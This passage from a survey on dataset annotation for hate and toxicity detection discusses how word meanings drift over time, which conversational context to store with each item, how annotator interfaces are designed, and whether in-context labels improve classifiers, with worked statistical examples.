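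Modern datasets age too. The posts in the Civil Comments archive date from 2015 to 2017, so a classifier trained on them today learns usage from about a decade ago.

Annotators who judge whether an old text is hateful are also judging both whether it was hostile by the usage of its time and whether it would harm a reader now. Willet's sentence was hostile in 1592 but would hurt few people today. The reverse can also happen. Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Contentiousness*, give the example of "half-blood", which old documents use for people of mixed descent. Many people now find this use offensive, although the word is still acceptable for animals and plants. A travel writer in 1900 could have written "our guide, a half-blood, knew the river well" as plain description, and the sentence could still hurt someone today.

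If the guide has no date, two careful annotators can disagree about it because one is judging whether it was hostile when it was written and the other whether it seems hostile to readers today. The gold label won't show which question the majority answered. A historian measuring hostility in 1900 needs the first judgement, while a library deciding whether to put a warning on the page needs the second, which may itself depend on the date because readers often make allowances for a text they know is old.

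Even "the usage of its time" is too vague, since Catholics and Protestants in 1592 would have described Willet's pamphlet differently. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, therefore requires models to answer as a particular kind of person from a particular period, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s or an Indian historian in the 1920s.

### A historical corpus labelled by present standards

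Brate and colleagues built one of the few labelled collections of old text, with 2,715 snippets from Dutch newspapers published between 1890 and 1941. Each snippet contains a word that might be contentious, their term for inappropriate or otherwise sensitive language. Humanities scholars labelled 150 snippets and 416 crowd workers labelled the rest, usually with at least seven people per snippet.

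*Contentious Contexts Corpus*, the dataset's documentation, reports that annotators could at first choose "Contentious", but that the team changed this option to "Contentious according to current standards" after a pilot. This made it clear which period's standards applied, but it means that the labels record only how present-day readers judge a word. The documentation suggests using the dataset to study how words change in meaning. Researchers can use it to show that newspapers used a word differently in 1900 and 1935, but not that people's tolerance of the word changed, because every annotator judged by the standards of about 2021.

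The surrounding text still affected the labels, since 52 of the 91 words were contentious in some snippets and not in others. All seven annotators of one passage objected to "barbarians" as a word for people who weren't Chinese, but none of the eight annotators of another objected to it when a socialist newspaper promised to take revenge without "the barbarians' weapons".

### How words gain and lose hostility

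Often, a neutral word becomes an insult. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hatevolution* that "gammon", a kind of ham, has also become a political insult in Britain. The older meaning is still in use, so an annotator who knows only that meaning will find nothing odd about the word.

Insults can also fade, as "foxes" did, or be adopted by the people they target. In 1906 a British newspaper coined "suffragette" to belittle women campaigning for the vote, and the campaigners began using it themselves. Today's reclaimed slurs have changed only partly, because many people still object when outsiders use them.

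A coded phrase gains a hostile meaning for a few people and keeps its ordinary one for everyone else, like the product names that forum users substituted for slurs. The date can show that a post was written before the code existed, but it can't distinguish the two meanings in later posts, because people use both at the same time.

An event can make an ordinary phrase threatening for a few weeks. Suppose someone throws a brick through a councillor's window. If another councillor receives the message "check your windows" the next day, it is probably a threat, but a year later it may be advice about draughts. The words mean the same thing in both cases, so an annotator would need the exact date and some local news to tell the difference.

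Lasting changes can also be quick. In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues looked for words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020, to help a classifier trained on 2019 tweets.

### HALTT: from 21,263 candidates to 19 words

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, released a list of English words that have become hostile while keeping their harmless meanings. Among them are "snowflake", "tart", "curry" and "shill". The researchers compared American newspapers from 1770–1964 with online posts from 2001–2024, and took definitions from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. They narrowed down the candidates in stages:

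| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combine nine lists of offensive terms | 21,263 |
| Keep basic word forms with a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both neutral and derogatory senses that appear in both old and recent texts | 2,503 |
| Ask a language model to check the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Ask language models to judge each word by past and present usage | 23 |
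| Check by hand | 19 |

The 19 words have 117 senses between them, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory.

The researchers hid the words because language models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. This happens because models learn mostly from recent text and developers then train them to follow modern moderation policies. In the masked-definition step, the researchers therefore gave the model a word's definitions without the word or any dates. For "snowflake", these include a crystal of snow and a person who is too easily offended. The model had to answer "True" if at least one meaning was offensive and at least one wasn't.

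Hiding the word is a sensible way to stop a model from reacting to the word's modern reputation, but this step doesn't test whether anything changed over time. It also largely repeats the previous step, which kept only words that Wiktionary marked as having both kinds of meaning. Going by those marks, the model should have answered "True" for all 2,503 words, but it did for only 522. When the researchers added solved examples and quotations to the prompt, the model kept 2,427. They considered that too lenient. After checking a sample of words by hand and confirming that five known examples had survived, they chose the stricter version. Many of the rejected words may have changed just as much as the 19 on the list, so HALTT can't show how common such changes are.

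The next step introduced the dates and relied on the historical judgement that the researchers distrusted. They asked two versions of Google's Gemini 3 to pick out hateful words, first as an early 20th-century linguist and then as a modern one, and flagged any word on which the answers differed. The results were unstable. Two runs of the same model shared about 20% of their flagged words, and runs of different models shared only about 5%. The researchers pooled ten runs for each model and kept the 23 words that both models had flagged at least once.

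The 23 included all five known examples, which the researchers treat as reassuring. But the historical prompt had given one of the five, "snowflake", as an example of a word to treat as inoffensive. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warns that models trained in the present can apply present norms to the past however carefully researchers prompt them.

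### What newspapers leave out

Every word on the HALTT list moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to the old newspapers, which rarely printed insults except in quotations. A word that was once mainly an insult might therefore not appear often enough to qualify. The nine starting lists probably contributed too, because people who compile offensive words have little reason to include a former insult that is no longer offensive at all.

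The comparison also mixes a change of date with a change of source. Most of the recent posts come from extremist forums, where people use insults that newspapers would not have printed at any date. Some of the hostile meanings are much older than the internet, such as "scab" for a strikebreaker, which strikers were already using in the 19th century.

The word counts can't show when a meaning appeared, because the researchers counted every use of a word together, regardless of meaning. "Karen" occurs 6,032 times in the newspapers, presumably almost always as a name. The definitions also include "knacker", but the counts are for "knocker".

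HALTT's biggest gap for an annotator is that it doesn't date the changes. Someone labelling a post from 1995 would learn that "snowflake" can be an insult, but not whether it already was one in 1995. Wiktionary has some dated quotations, including one from 1996 for the sense "a person who thinks they are special" and one from 2019 for "a person who is easily offended". Each quotation proves only that someone had used that meaning by that date, and Franzese and colleagues found such dates too sparse to rely on.

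*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers more old text to work with. It released the text of 1,473,635 newspaper scans from 1795–1930, divided into 83.1 million articles, advertisements and other pieces. Researchers can use this text to find out how people used a word in a given decade, but its language is restrained, as in other newspapers, and it has no labels for hostility. The software that read the scans can also guess damaged words. It correctly restored "Storage-Rooms" in one faded advertisement, but it can also guess wrong, and might put a modern word in place of an old one.

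Pamphlets avoid the problem of restraint, since many 16th-century writers published them to attack their opponents. But a collection of pamphlets will overstate how often people insulted one another in ordinary life.

### Whether classifiers lose accuracy on later posts

If hostile language changes, a classifier should gradually get worse at recognising it. Franzese and colleagues cite research in which hate speech classifiers' scores fell by more than 10–15% on posts written long before or after their training data.

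Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F-scores for hateful posts fell over that period, while their scores for other posts rose. The score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, dropped from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

However, an F-score also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates. The results reveal that this happened. One model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called everything non-hateful. If q is the share of posts that really are non-hateful, such a model has a precision of q and a recall of 1, so its F-score for non-hateful posts is

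F = 2q / (1 + q), which gives q = F / (2 − F)

Its score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%.

With those shares, each model's two F-scores are enough to work out roughly what it got wrong:

| Model | F-score for hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful posts it found | Other posts it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 80% → 81% | 30% → 36% |
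| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 48% → 48% | 43% → 44% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72 → 0.50 | 78% → 69% | 40% → 45% |

The paper uses mT0-large to illustrate the decline, but that model was about as accurate in 2022 as in 2017. GPT-4o found the same proportion of hateful posts in both years and raised somewhat more false alarms in 2022. Even if its error rates hadn't changed, its F-score would have dropped to about 0.64. FLAN-T5-large seems to have got worse, but the scores for 2017 appear to come from only about 120 posts, so that decline could be due to chance. Language change may well have harmed some of these models, but the falling F-scores are weak evidence that it did.

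The paper's second experiment avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newly coined one, such as "doomscrolling", chosen to preserve the meaning, so a model's answer should stay the same. GPT-4o changed its answer in 9.4% of cases, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. New words can evidently change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, although the researchers didn't check whether an unusual old word would have had the same effect.

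They also found that models' rankings on four standard hate speech tests didn't predict their rankings on the dated posts. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, all compatible with zero. A good score on an undated test therefore gives little assurance that a model will do well on posts from a particular year.

Models trained on modern text have the opposite problem with historical sources. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) found that a classifier lost accuracy when they rewrote its test sentences in older styles, and that a leading language model's reading of 17th-century sources differed from a careful human reading.

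### What a date can repair

The date of a post lets an annotator rule out meanings that didn't exist yet and look up what was in the news at the time. It also lets researchers test a classifier on posts written after its training data. The date of labelling shows them which labels may need checking again. If the annotators also recorded whether they were judging by past or present standards, later users won't mistake one kind of label for the other.

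An annotator can know the date of a text without knowing how people spoke at the time. Someone who knows that Willet wrote in 1592 still has to know what Protestants meant by "foxes". Knowing the year also does little to help an annotator understand codes that only one forum used.

A dated glossary can supply some of this knowledge. It could start from *Words Matter*, a guide by the Dutch National Museum of World Cultures that describes the history of sensitive terms and suggests alternatives. In *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023) searched four large reference datasets for the guide's terms and found that warnings about outdated terms were rare and inconsistent. They also had to separate meanings, since "primitive" is contentious in "primitive society" but not in "primitive data type". A glossary for annotators would need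 to do the same and record when and among whom each meaning was current. It would also need a date, because its advice about present usage will become outdated.

Older texts may need specialist annotators. The humanities scholars who labelled the Dutch newspapers agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.46 to 0.65, while the crowd workers' alpha was typically about 0.4. The scholars agreed unanimously on five snippets. At least 93% of crowd workers gave the same answer as the scholars on three of these, but only 40% and 56% did on the other two.

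Specialists can disagree badly too. Hoeken and colleagues had two historians rate how hateful 50 words were in passages from the pamphlets. Seven words counted as hateful under one historian's ratings, and 35 did under the other's. Part of the gap arose because a single "weakly hateful" rating was enough to count a word as hateful. But the historians' agreement on individual passages was also only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.315. The researchers acknowledge that nobody may ever recover past connotations perfectly.

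Historians also can't read millions of newspaper articles, so Johansen and colleagues recommend having a model label everything and an expert label a random sample, then using the sample to correct the model's total. Suppose a historian labels 200 of 10,000 articles from 1900 and calls 20% of them hostile, while the model calls 32% of the same 200 hostile. The model overstates hostility by about 12 percentage points. If it calls 30% of the other 9,800 articles hostile, the corrected estimate is 30 − 12 = 18%.

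The researchers tested this approach on Stockholm tax records from 1920, using a program that guessed each taxpayer's gender from their name. The program's mistakes reduced the estimated pay gap between men and women from 0.822 to 0.713 on a logarithmic scale. Correcting for these mistakes with a random 10% sample brought the estimate back to 0.814.

This method can show whether newspapers became more hostile between 1900 and 1930, but it doesn't show which of the model's individual labels are wrong, so it can't by itself produce a reliable training set. It also assumes that the expert is right. If two historians disagreed as much as the two who read the pamphlets, the corrected total would depend heavily on which of them labelled the sample.

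## What to store with each item and how to show it

Different kinds of missing context cause different mistakes, so dataset builders can choose what to store based on which mistakes they most want to prevent. Without the parent comment, an annotator may take "Keep the hell out" for an order, and without the date, they may take Willet's "foxes" for animals.

| Context to store | A mistake it can prevent |
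|---|---|
| Parent comment | Taking a film title for an order to go away |
| Earlier thread | Taking two people's play-acting for a real quarrel |
| Title or topic | Missing that a joke about bombing "the room" refers to a room full of politicians |
| Community and its rules | Calling a referral code spam in a forum for sharing them |
| Date | Reading a modern insult into an old text |
| Speaker's role | Confusing a parent's "good girl" with a boss's |
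| Attached media | Missing that a caption condemns the picture it accompanies |
| Deleted neighbours | Assuming that a reply answers whichever comment now stands above it |

The parent comment is the first context to store, but it isn't always enough. In *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators read Reddit conversations from the beginning and recorded, for each label, whether they had needed earlier posts to choose it. They had for about 25–32% of the abuse labels. The earlier posts mostly showed whom a word like "they" referred to, or that a reply such as "Go do it!" was encouraging someone else's threat. Annotators sometimes needed several earlier comments rather than just one.

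Builders should store the text of these neighbours, since a list of IDs becomes less useful as posts disappear. They should also store each comment's posting time and which comment it answers, because its position on the page is unreliable. Ljubešić and colleagues could order the replies to a YouTube comment by time, but had to treat the order of the comments themselves as unknown because YouTube arranges them differently on different platforms.

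Pictures matter when the text comments on them. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) includes a tweet that describes a meme as "violence wrapped in hate speech". A model labelled the tweet homophobic, but the correct label is "not hateful" because the writer is condemning the meme. Without the picture, someone labelling the tweet wouldn't know what the writer was condemning. They might also blame the writer for the meme if they saw it without the text.

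Gaps in a thread need their own entries. The Reddit data that Vidgen and colleagues collected contains comments marked "deleted", others marked "removed", and blank entries that turned out to be images or posts with only a title. If a dataset builder drops these entries, the comment after a gap will look like a reply to the one before it. A line reading "one comment is missing here" prevents that.

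### A complete record

Here is an invented record for a comment on a local football forum:

| Field | Stored value | Shown to annotators? |
|---|---|---|
| Target comment | "Somebody put him out of his misery." | Yes |
| Parent comment | "Our poor keeper looks like he wants to go home." | Yes |
| Earlier thread | "At least it's stopped raining", then one missing comment | Yes |
| Title | "Half-time thread" | Yes |
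| Community and rules | Supporters' forum; jokes about players allowed, personal abuse banned | Yes |
| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 15:52 | Yes |
| Speaker's role | Supporter, not a player or club official | Yes |
| Attached media | Photo of the scoreboard, 0–9, posted with the parent comment | Yes |
| Reply links | Comment 4 answers comment 3, which answers comment 2 (missing) | As layout |
| Reason for the gap | Moderators removed comment 2 | No |
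| Context-free labels | 4 toxic, 1 not toxic; 2 of the 5 ticked "cannot tell without more" | No |
| In-context labels | 5 not toxic | No |
| Context that annotators used | Parent comment (5 people), photo (2) | No |
| Labelling details | April 2026, guidelines version 3, no later replies shown | No |

Read alone, the comment could be a call to kill someone. The parent comment and the photo show that the writer wants the team to substitute its goalkeeper. Few posts will need every field, and some fields can help to identify people, so builders should leave out any that their labels don't depend on.

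### Cutting a thread to a readable length

Reddit threads branch, because several people can reply to the same comment, and an annotator can't be expected to read hundreds of comments to label one. Schouten, Markov and Vossen faced this problem when they built *ToxiREX*, a collection of Reddit comments in six languages. They could have kept only comments near the top of each thread, but that would have thrown away many interesting ones. Instead, they cut each thread into chains in which every comment replies to the one before:

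1. List every chain that runs from a top-level comment down to a comment with no replies.
2. Discard chains of fewer than three comments.
3. Give each remaining chain the score |L − 5| + B, where L is its number of comments and B is the number of those comments that have more than one reply.
4. Keep the chain with the lowest score, remove its comments from the thread, and start again until no usable chain is left.

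The first part of the score favours chains of about five comments. The second part favours chains with few branching points, because removing a comment that has several replies disconnects those replies from one another.

Take an invented thread of nine comments:

```
1
└─ 2
   ├─ 3
   │  └─ 4
   └─ 5
      ├─ 6
      │  └─ 7
      │     └─ 8
      └─ 9
```

Comments 2 and 5 are the branching points. There are three possible chains:

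| Chain | Length | Branching points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1–2–5–6–7–8 | 6 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1–2–5–9 | 4 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The method picks the first chain. Removing it leaves 5–6–7–8, which is long enough to keep, and 5–9, which isn't. After the second round, only comment 9 is left out. Starting with the six-comment chain would have left out comments 3, 4 and 9.

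The shortest chains in the published dataset have four comments instead of three, probably because the minimum of three doesn't count the last comment. This difference doesn't change the example.

A more serious drawback is that the method can separate a reply from the comment it answers. Comment 5 is a reply to comment 2, but comment 2 now belongs to another chain. The annotator who labels comment 5 therefore sees the title and text of the original post but not comment 2. A contextual dataset is meant to prevent this. A simple repair is to show comments 1 and 2 again above the second chain, in grey and without asking for labels. This gives the annotator two more comments to read, but every reply then appears with its parent.

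*ToxiREX* showed annotators the whole chain, including any replies that came after the target, while Vidgen and colleagues had annotators judge each comment by what came before it. If the labels will be used to train a moderation tool, annotators probably shouldn't see later replies, because a moderator judging a new post won't have them.

### Getting annotators to read the context

Annotators may not read a thread even when it is on the screen, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues found before they added their question about the parent. Yu and colleagues instead made workers wait before the target appeared and again before they could submit a label, with longer waits for longer comments. They also blocked workers who submitted more than ten labels at an average of under five seconds each, half the time the task had taken in a pilot.

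A delay gives annotators time to read the thread, but they can use it to look at something else. A question about the parent is a better check, but asking how toxic the parent is may make annotators look for toxicity. A factual question, such as whom "him" refers to in the football comment, would avoid this. Asking such a question on a random tenth of items would probably be enough to catch annotators who skip the thread.

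*ToxiREX* makes annotators show their understanding in another way. Anyone who finds a harmful implication in a comment must write it as a sentence, which stays on screen while they answer further questions about it. The software also turns some of their answers into a plain English sentence that the next questions refer to, so an annotator who has misread the thread may notice that the sentence is wrong.

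The layout should make it obvious which comment to judge. The same interface highlights the target in yellow and keeps a copy at the top of the page as the annotator scrolls. This helps avoid the confusion in Madhyastha and colleagues' Reddit experiment, where workers had to judge the post and the comment together. Yu and colleagues replaced usernames with "User_A" and "User_B", which hides who the writers are but still distinguishes them. In a longer thread, each person should keep the same placeholder throughout, so annotators can tell a continuing quarrel from a series of separate remarks.

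Another option is to show context only when annotators ask for it, as Wallace and colleagues did in their irony study. Their annotators were consistently more confident after looking at the context, and the software logged every request. Showing context on request saves reading time, but it works only if annotators realise they are missing something. Someone who is sure that "Keep the hell out" is an order has no reason to ask for context. A sensible compromise is to show the parent comment and title every time and put the rest behind a button.

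### Explaining unfamiliar words

An annotator can read the whole thread and still not know what a particular word or phrase in it means. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, point out that unfamiliar slang can make it hard to judge whether a text is toxic and which group it targets. Phrases made of ordinary words can also be misread. Vidgen and colleagues explain that people use "orange man bad" to support Donald Trump by mocking his critics, though it looks like an insult to him.

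In 2024, researchers tested adding background explanations of hate speech terms to the texts annotators labelled. They compared labels from people in the targeted groups with labels from people outside them, before and after adding the explanations. Agreement rose by up to 11.3% on average, and the outsiders' labels moved closer to those of the targeted groups. This suggests that some of the difference between the groups comes from knowledge of vocabulary, which is much easier to give annotators than experience.

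But the explanations could also have raised agreement by suggesting the answer. A note that says only "this word is an insult for immigrants" may lead annotators to label the post hateful, even if the writer is quoting the word to object to it. *Hateful Word in Context Classification* (2024) confirms that a word's definition doesn't always settle whether a particular use is hateful. Definitions helped its models overall, but not with words whose hateful connotations vary. A glossary should therefore give the harmless meanings as well as the hateful ones and leave the choice to the annotator.

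Short, structured notes may work best. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations helped professional moderators decide faster. But the experiment tested moderation, so it doesn't show that such notes improve dataset labels.

### What to record with the label

Later users need to know exactly what each annotator saw, so the record for each item should list what was on the screen. "Labelled in context" could mean one parent comment or 200 comments and a video, and even within one dataset, some items will have a missing parent comment or a picture that failed to load.

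Each item should also show whether the context made a difference. Vidgen and colleagues marked labels "Current" if the entry alone was enough and "Previous" if the annotator had needed earlier posts. The mark is useful and takes little effort, but they didn't use it for neutral entries. It therefore identifies posts that looked harmless until annotators read the thread, but misses posts that looked harmful and turned out to be innocent. The football comment would simply be "neutral", with no sign that it had looked like a threat. Builders should collect the mark for every label, including neutral.

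Annotators also need a way to say that they don't have enough information to judge a post. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a project on language about autistic people, annotators discussed the sentences they had found difficult, and more than half of these needed more context. Many datasets offer an answer such as "Hard to Say", but that doesn't show why the post was hard to judge. For example, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) has annotators choose "unclear" both when they can't tell whether a reply agrees with an earlier text and when the reply partly agrees. More context might help with the first kind of reply, but it wouldn't change the second.

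*ToxiREX* is more precise. When annotators rate how strongly an author seems to believe or want something, they can choose "Not applicable", which the paper defines as too little information in the comment and its context. An annotator could easily take that label to mean that the question doesn't apply, so "Cannot tell without more" would be clearer.

It's best to collect the "cannot tell without more" answer alongside a guess, as in the sample record. The annotator always chooses "toxic" or "not toxic". If they also tick "cannot tell without more", they choose from a short list of what might be missing, such as an earlier comment, the meaning of a word or the relationship between the speakers. Lazy annotators gain nothing by ticking the box, since they still have to choose a label. The builders learn which posts to send out again and what to add.

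Builders should collect both context-free and in-context labels for a random subset of posts. The experiments on toxicity suggest having different people label the two versions, with both groups drawn from the same pool, working at the same time, and answering the same questions in panels of the same size. A second context-free panel would let builders measure rater noise. Suppose the two context-free panels reach different majority labels on 9% of posts, while a context-free panel and the in-context panel differ on 15%. Noise alone could then account for about nine of those 15 percentage points, and the other six would be evidence that context mattered.

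### Where to document all this

Two standard documents can hold the information that applies to the whole dataset. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describes whose language a text dataset contains, who labelled it and in what situation people wrote it. A datasheet can describe any kind of dataset, and covers why and how a team collected the data and what others should use it for. The appendix to Vidgen and colleagues' paper includes a data statement and explains how they chose the forums.

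A builder could use either format to explain the rule for cutting threads, the wording of the questions, which stored fields annotators couldn't see, and whether they judged old posts by past or present standards. A picture of the labelling screen would show many details that a written description leaves unclear. *ToxiREX* provides one, along with its full list of 25 questions and details of its annotators. For instance, the three people who labelled the Arabic comments came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, so they may have read some expressions differently.

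Neither document can replace the record for each item. A data statement can show that annotators normally saw the parent comment, but only an item's own record can show that its parent was missing.

### When context misleads

An angry thread can make a harmless reply look angry too. "Thanks for explaining" may be sincere, but after ten insults it will probably look sarcastic. Yu and colleagues showed annotators only the parent comment, partly because they were concerned, citing earlier research, that a full conversation would influence annotators' own stance and introduce bias. Comparing labels with and without context shows how often the labels change, but not whether the changes are correct. A better test would show the same parent comment and reply after a calm exchange and after a heated one on the same subject. If annotators found the reply more toxic after the heated exchange, the mood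 of the thread would be affecting their labels.

Long threads can also tire annotators. Ljubešić and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, but their students agreed with each other more when they read whole threads of 10 to 200 comments. Those students were experienced and labelled every comment they read. Crowd workers who label one comment at a time have much less reason to read the rest of the thread. The right length therefore depends on the annotators, and a builder can find it by testing several lengths in a pilot.

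Vidgen and colleagues noticed a further risk of reading a thread in order. If annotators missed abuse early in a thread, they also missed every later comment whose label depended on it. For example, someone who doesn't realise that the first comment mocks a religion won't recognise the replies as support or counter speech. The team had two people label each thread separately and then discuss every disagreement with an expert, which would catch these mistakes unless both had misread the same comment.

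Some metadata reveals how other people judged a post or its author. If annotators can see that moderators removed a post, that readers voted it down or that its author was later banned, many will agree with that judgement. Builders can store such information for later analysis but should hide it from annotators, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with Wikipedia's blocks. For the missing football comment, the sample record shows annotators that there is a gap but not that moderators caused it, since knowing this might make them suspicious of everyone in the thread.

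Asking annotators about themselves can have a similar effect. A question about their religion just before they label posts about religion may change how they read the posts. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), one group gave its identity details only after labelling, so that thinking about identity wouldn't influence the labels. The other group gave them first, because the experiment was about encouraging people to draw on their experience. Builders should leave such questions until the end unless they want that effect.

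### Mistakes that no field can repair

Sometimes only the author knows what a post meant. If one chess player writes "Good luck tomorrow, you'll need it" to another, annotators may be unable to tell whether this is friendly teasing or an attempt to unsettle an opponent, even with the full thread, the club's rules and both players' roles. "Cannot tell" is then the correct final label, and adding more context will only encourage annotators to invent a story.

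Vague definitions are a different problem from missing context. The annotators in the project on language about autistic people struggled to separate ableist speech (prejudice against disabled people generally) from anti-autistic speech, and implicit from explicit prejudice. The researchers solved this by working with the annotators to design a simpler scheme, built around a yes-or-no question about the target group. Clear rules can also settle cases that look like missing context. Under the guidelines in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, accusing someone of being hateful counts as hate only if the comment also degrades them. An annotator who had the whole thread but not that rule might still label the accusation hateful.

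Even with context and detailed questions, people disagree. Three annotators per language read the *ToxiREX* threads, but their agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was only moderate (average Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). For 47 English comments that all three annotators agreed had a toxic implication, the share with identical answers about that implication ranged from 34% to 82%, depending on the question. After the annotators corrected their mistakes and counted different but correct answers as agreement, the share was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from readings that each annotator accepted as reasonable. This is encouraging, but the annotators were judging their own disagreements, and the analysis excluded every comment on which they had disagreed about toxicity.

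Private messages may be even harder to label. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), annotators read the ten messages before each Instagram message they labelled. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.112. If both flagged messages equally often, those figures imply that each flagged about 1.6% of messages, and that they agreed on only about one in 15 of the messages that either flagged. Ten messages may not show what two people who know each other will tolerate, but the annotators may also have had different ideas of harassment.

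When people understand a post in the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable, the dataset should keep their separate answers. Chance and colleagues argue that dividing annotators into members of the targeted group and outsiders isn't enough, because members of one community differ among themselves. Researchers can keep every answer without treating them all as equally good. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms*, warn against conflating hate with offence. Someone who says a joke about their religion offends them is very unlikely to be wrong about that, but annotators can be wrong about whether the joke attacks people for their religion. Researchers should therefore ask annotators about offence and hate separately.

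## Whether in-context labels improve classifiers and LLM labellers

Researchers can make two changes to help software take context into account. They can train a classifier on in-context labels, and they can let it read the parent comment as well as the target. Experiments often make both changes at once or try only one, so a single result rarely shows how much each contributes. There are four combinations:

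| Training labels | What the classifier reads | What the combination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Target only | How well an ordinary classifier does |
| In-context | Target only | Whether better labels help a classifier that can't see the context |
| Context-free | Target and parent | Whether a classifier can use a parent comment that its annotators never saw |
| In-context | Target and parent | Whether the two changes work together |

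Annotators who saw the film question would probably label "Keep the hell out" harmless. A classifier trained on this label but given only those four words has no information about the film, although it can learn that comments containing "hell" are often less hostile than they look. If the classifier is given the film question but trained on context-free labels, the question does little to help it predict those labels, because it had no effect on them. To learn how context changes a label, the classifier needs both the context and labels that depend on it.

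A fair comparison requires testing all four classifiers against the same labels, preferably in-context ones. Otherwise, a change in score may only mean that one test was harder than another.

### The first test of all four combinations

Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran this comparison in 2020 with their 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of which annotators had labelled alone and half in context. They tested every classifier on in-context labels. Their measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for BERT:

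| Training labels | Target only | Target and parent |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 0.759 | 0.733 |
| In-context | 0.735 | 0.735 |

The standard errors ranged from 0.015 to 0.039, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also tested Perspective, which was trained on millions of context-free labels, by pasting the parent comment onto the target before scoring it. Its AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.819, but this improvement wasn't statistically significant either.

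The paper reports no evidence that context helps classifiers, but so few of the comments were toxic that the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. After the researchers split the data, a classifier trained on about 35 toxic comments with context-free labels or 91 with in-context labels, and each test set contained about 30 toxic comments. With that few, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05.

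### How a real improvement disappears in the average

Even a much larger test can hide a useful improvement if few posts depend on context. Suppose 5% of posts do, about the share of labels that changed in the small Wikipedia experiment, and that reading the parent raises a classifier's accuracy on them from 40% to 60%. Its overall accuracy then rises by only

0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point

In a test of 1,000 posts, the standard error of a classifier with 90% accuracy is

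√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about one percentage point as well. The improvement is as large as the ordinary uncertainty in the score.

Testing the old and new classifiers on the same posts helps because researchers can then ignore posts that both get right or both get wrong. In this example, 50 of the 1,000 posts depend on context. On those 50, the new classifier might correct 15 of the old one's errors and make five new ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But retraining a classifier also changes some of its answers on posts that don't depend on context. If those changes corrected 19 errors and introduced 19 others, the totals would be 34 errors corrected and 24 introduced. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

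Researchers can solve this problem with a bigger test, since 10,000 posts would cut the standard error to 0.3 points. They can also report results separately for the posts that depend on context.

### When the test changes too

Menini and colleagues' results seem at first to show that context makes classifiers much worse. They trained two versions of BERT on their 8,018 tweets. One read each tweet alone and learned from context-free labels, while the other also read the preceding tweet and learned from in-context labels. The F-score for abusive tweets was 0.826 for the first version and 0.572 for the second. The gap was similar when both versions had the same number of abusive tweets (0.839 against 0.587).

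But they tested each version on its own kind of label, and the context-free test was probably easier because swearing predicted those labels so well. They also didn't train a classifier on in-context labels with only the tweet as input, so the experiment can't show whether including the context helped.

The two tests differed substantially in which tweets counted as abusive. 1,472 tweets were labelled abusive without context and 800 with it, but only 601 were labelled abusive both times. A classifier that reproduced the context-free labels perfectly would have a precision of 601/1,472 = 0.41 and a recall of 601/800 = 0.75 on the in-context test, for an F-score of 0.53. BERT's 0.572 is slightly better than that, though well below 0.826.

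Conversely, a classifier that labelled every tweet exactly as the annotators with context did would score 0.53 on the context-free test, far below the version of BERT that was not given the conversation. Rater noise accounts for some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels. Even so, a benchmark with context-free labels can rank a classifier that interprets tweets well in context below one that relies mostly on swear words. In-context labels are therefore valuable for testing, even if they turn out to add little as training data.

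### Tests that concentrate on context-dependent posts

Xenos and colleagues looked separately at posts with different levels of context sensitivity. They measured Perspective's error as the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who called the post toxic in context. Adding the parent comment clearly reduced the error only for posts whose context sensitivity was at least 0.2 in either direction. The benefit didn't show clearly across all 10,000 posts because many of them didn't depend on context.

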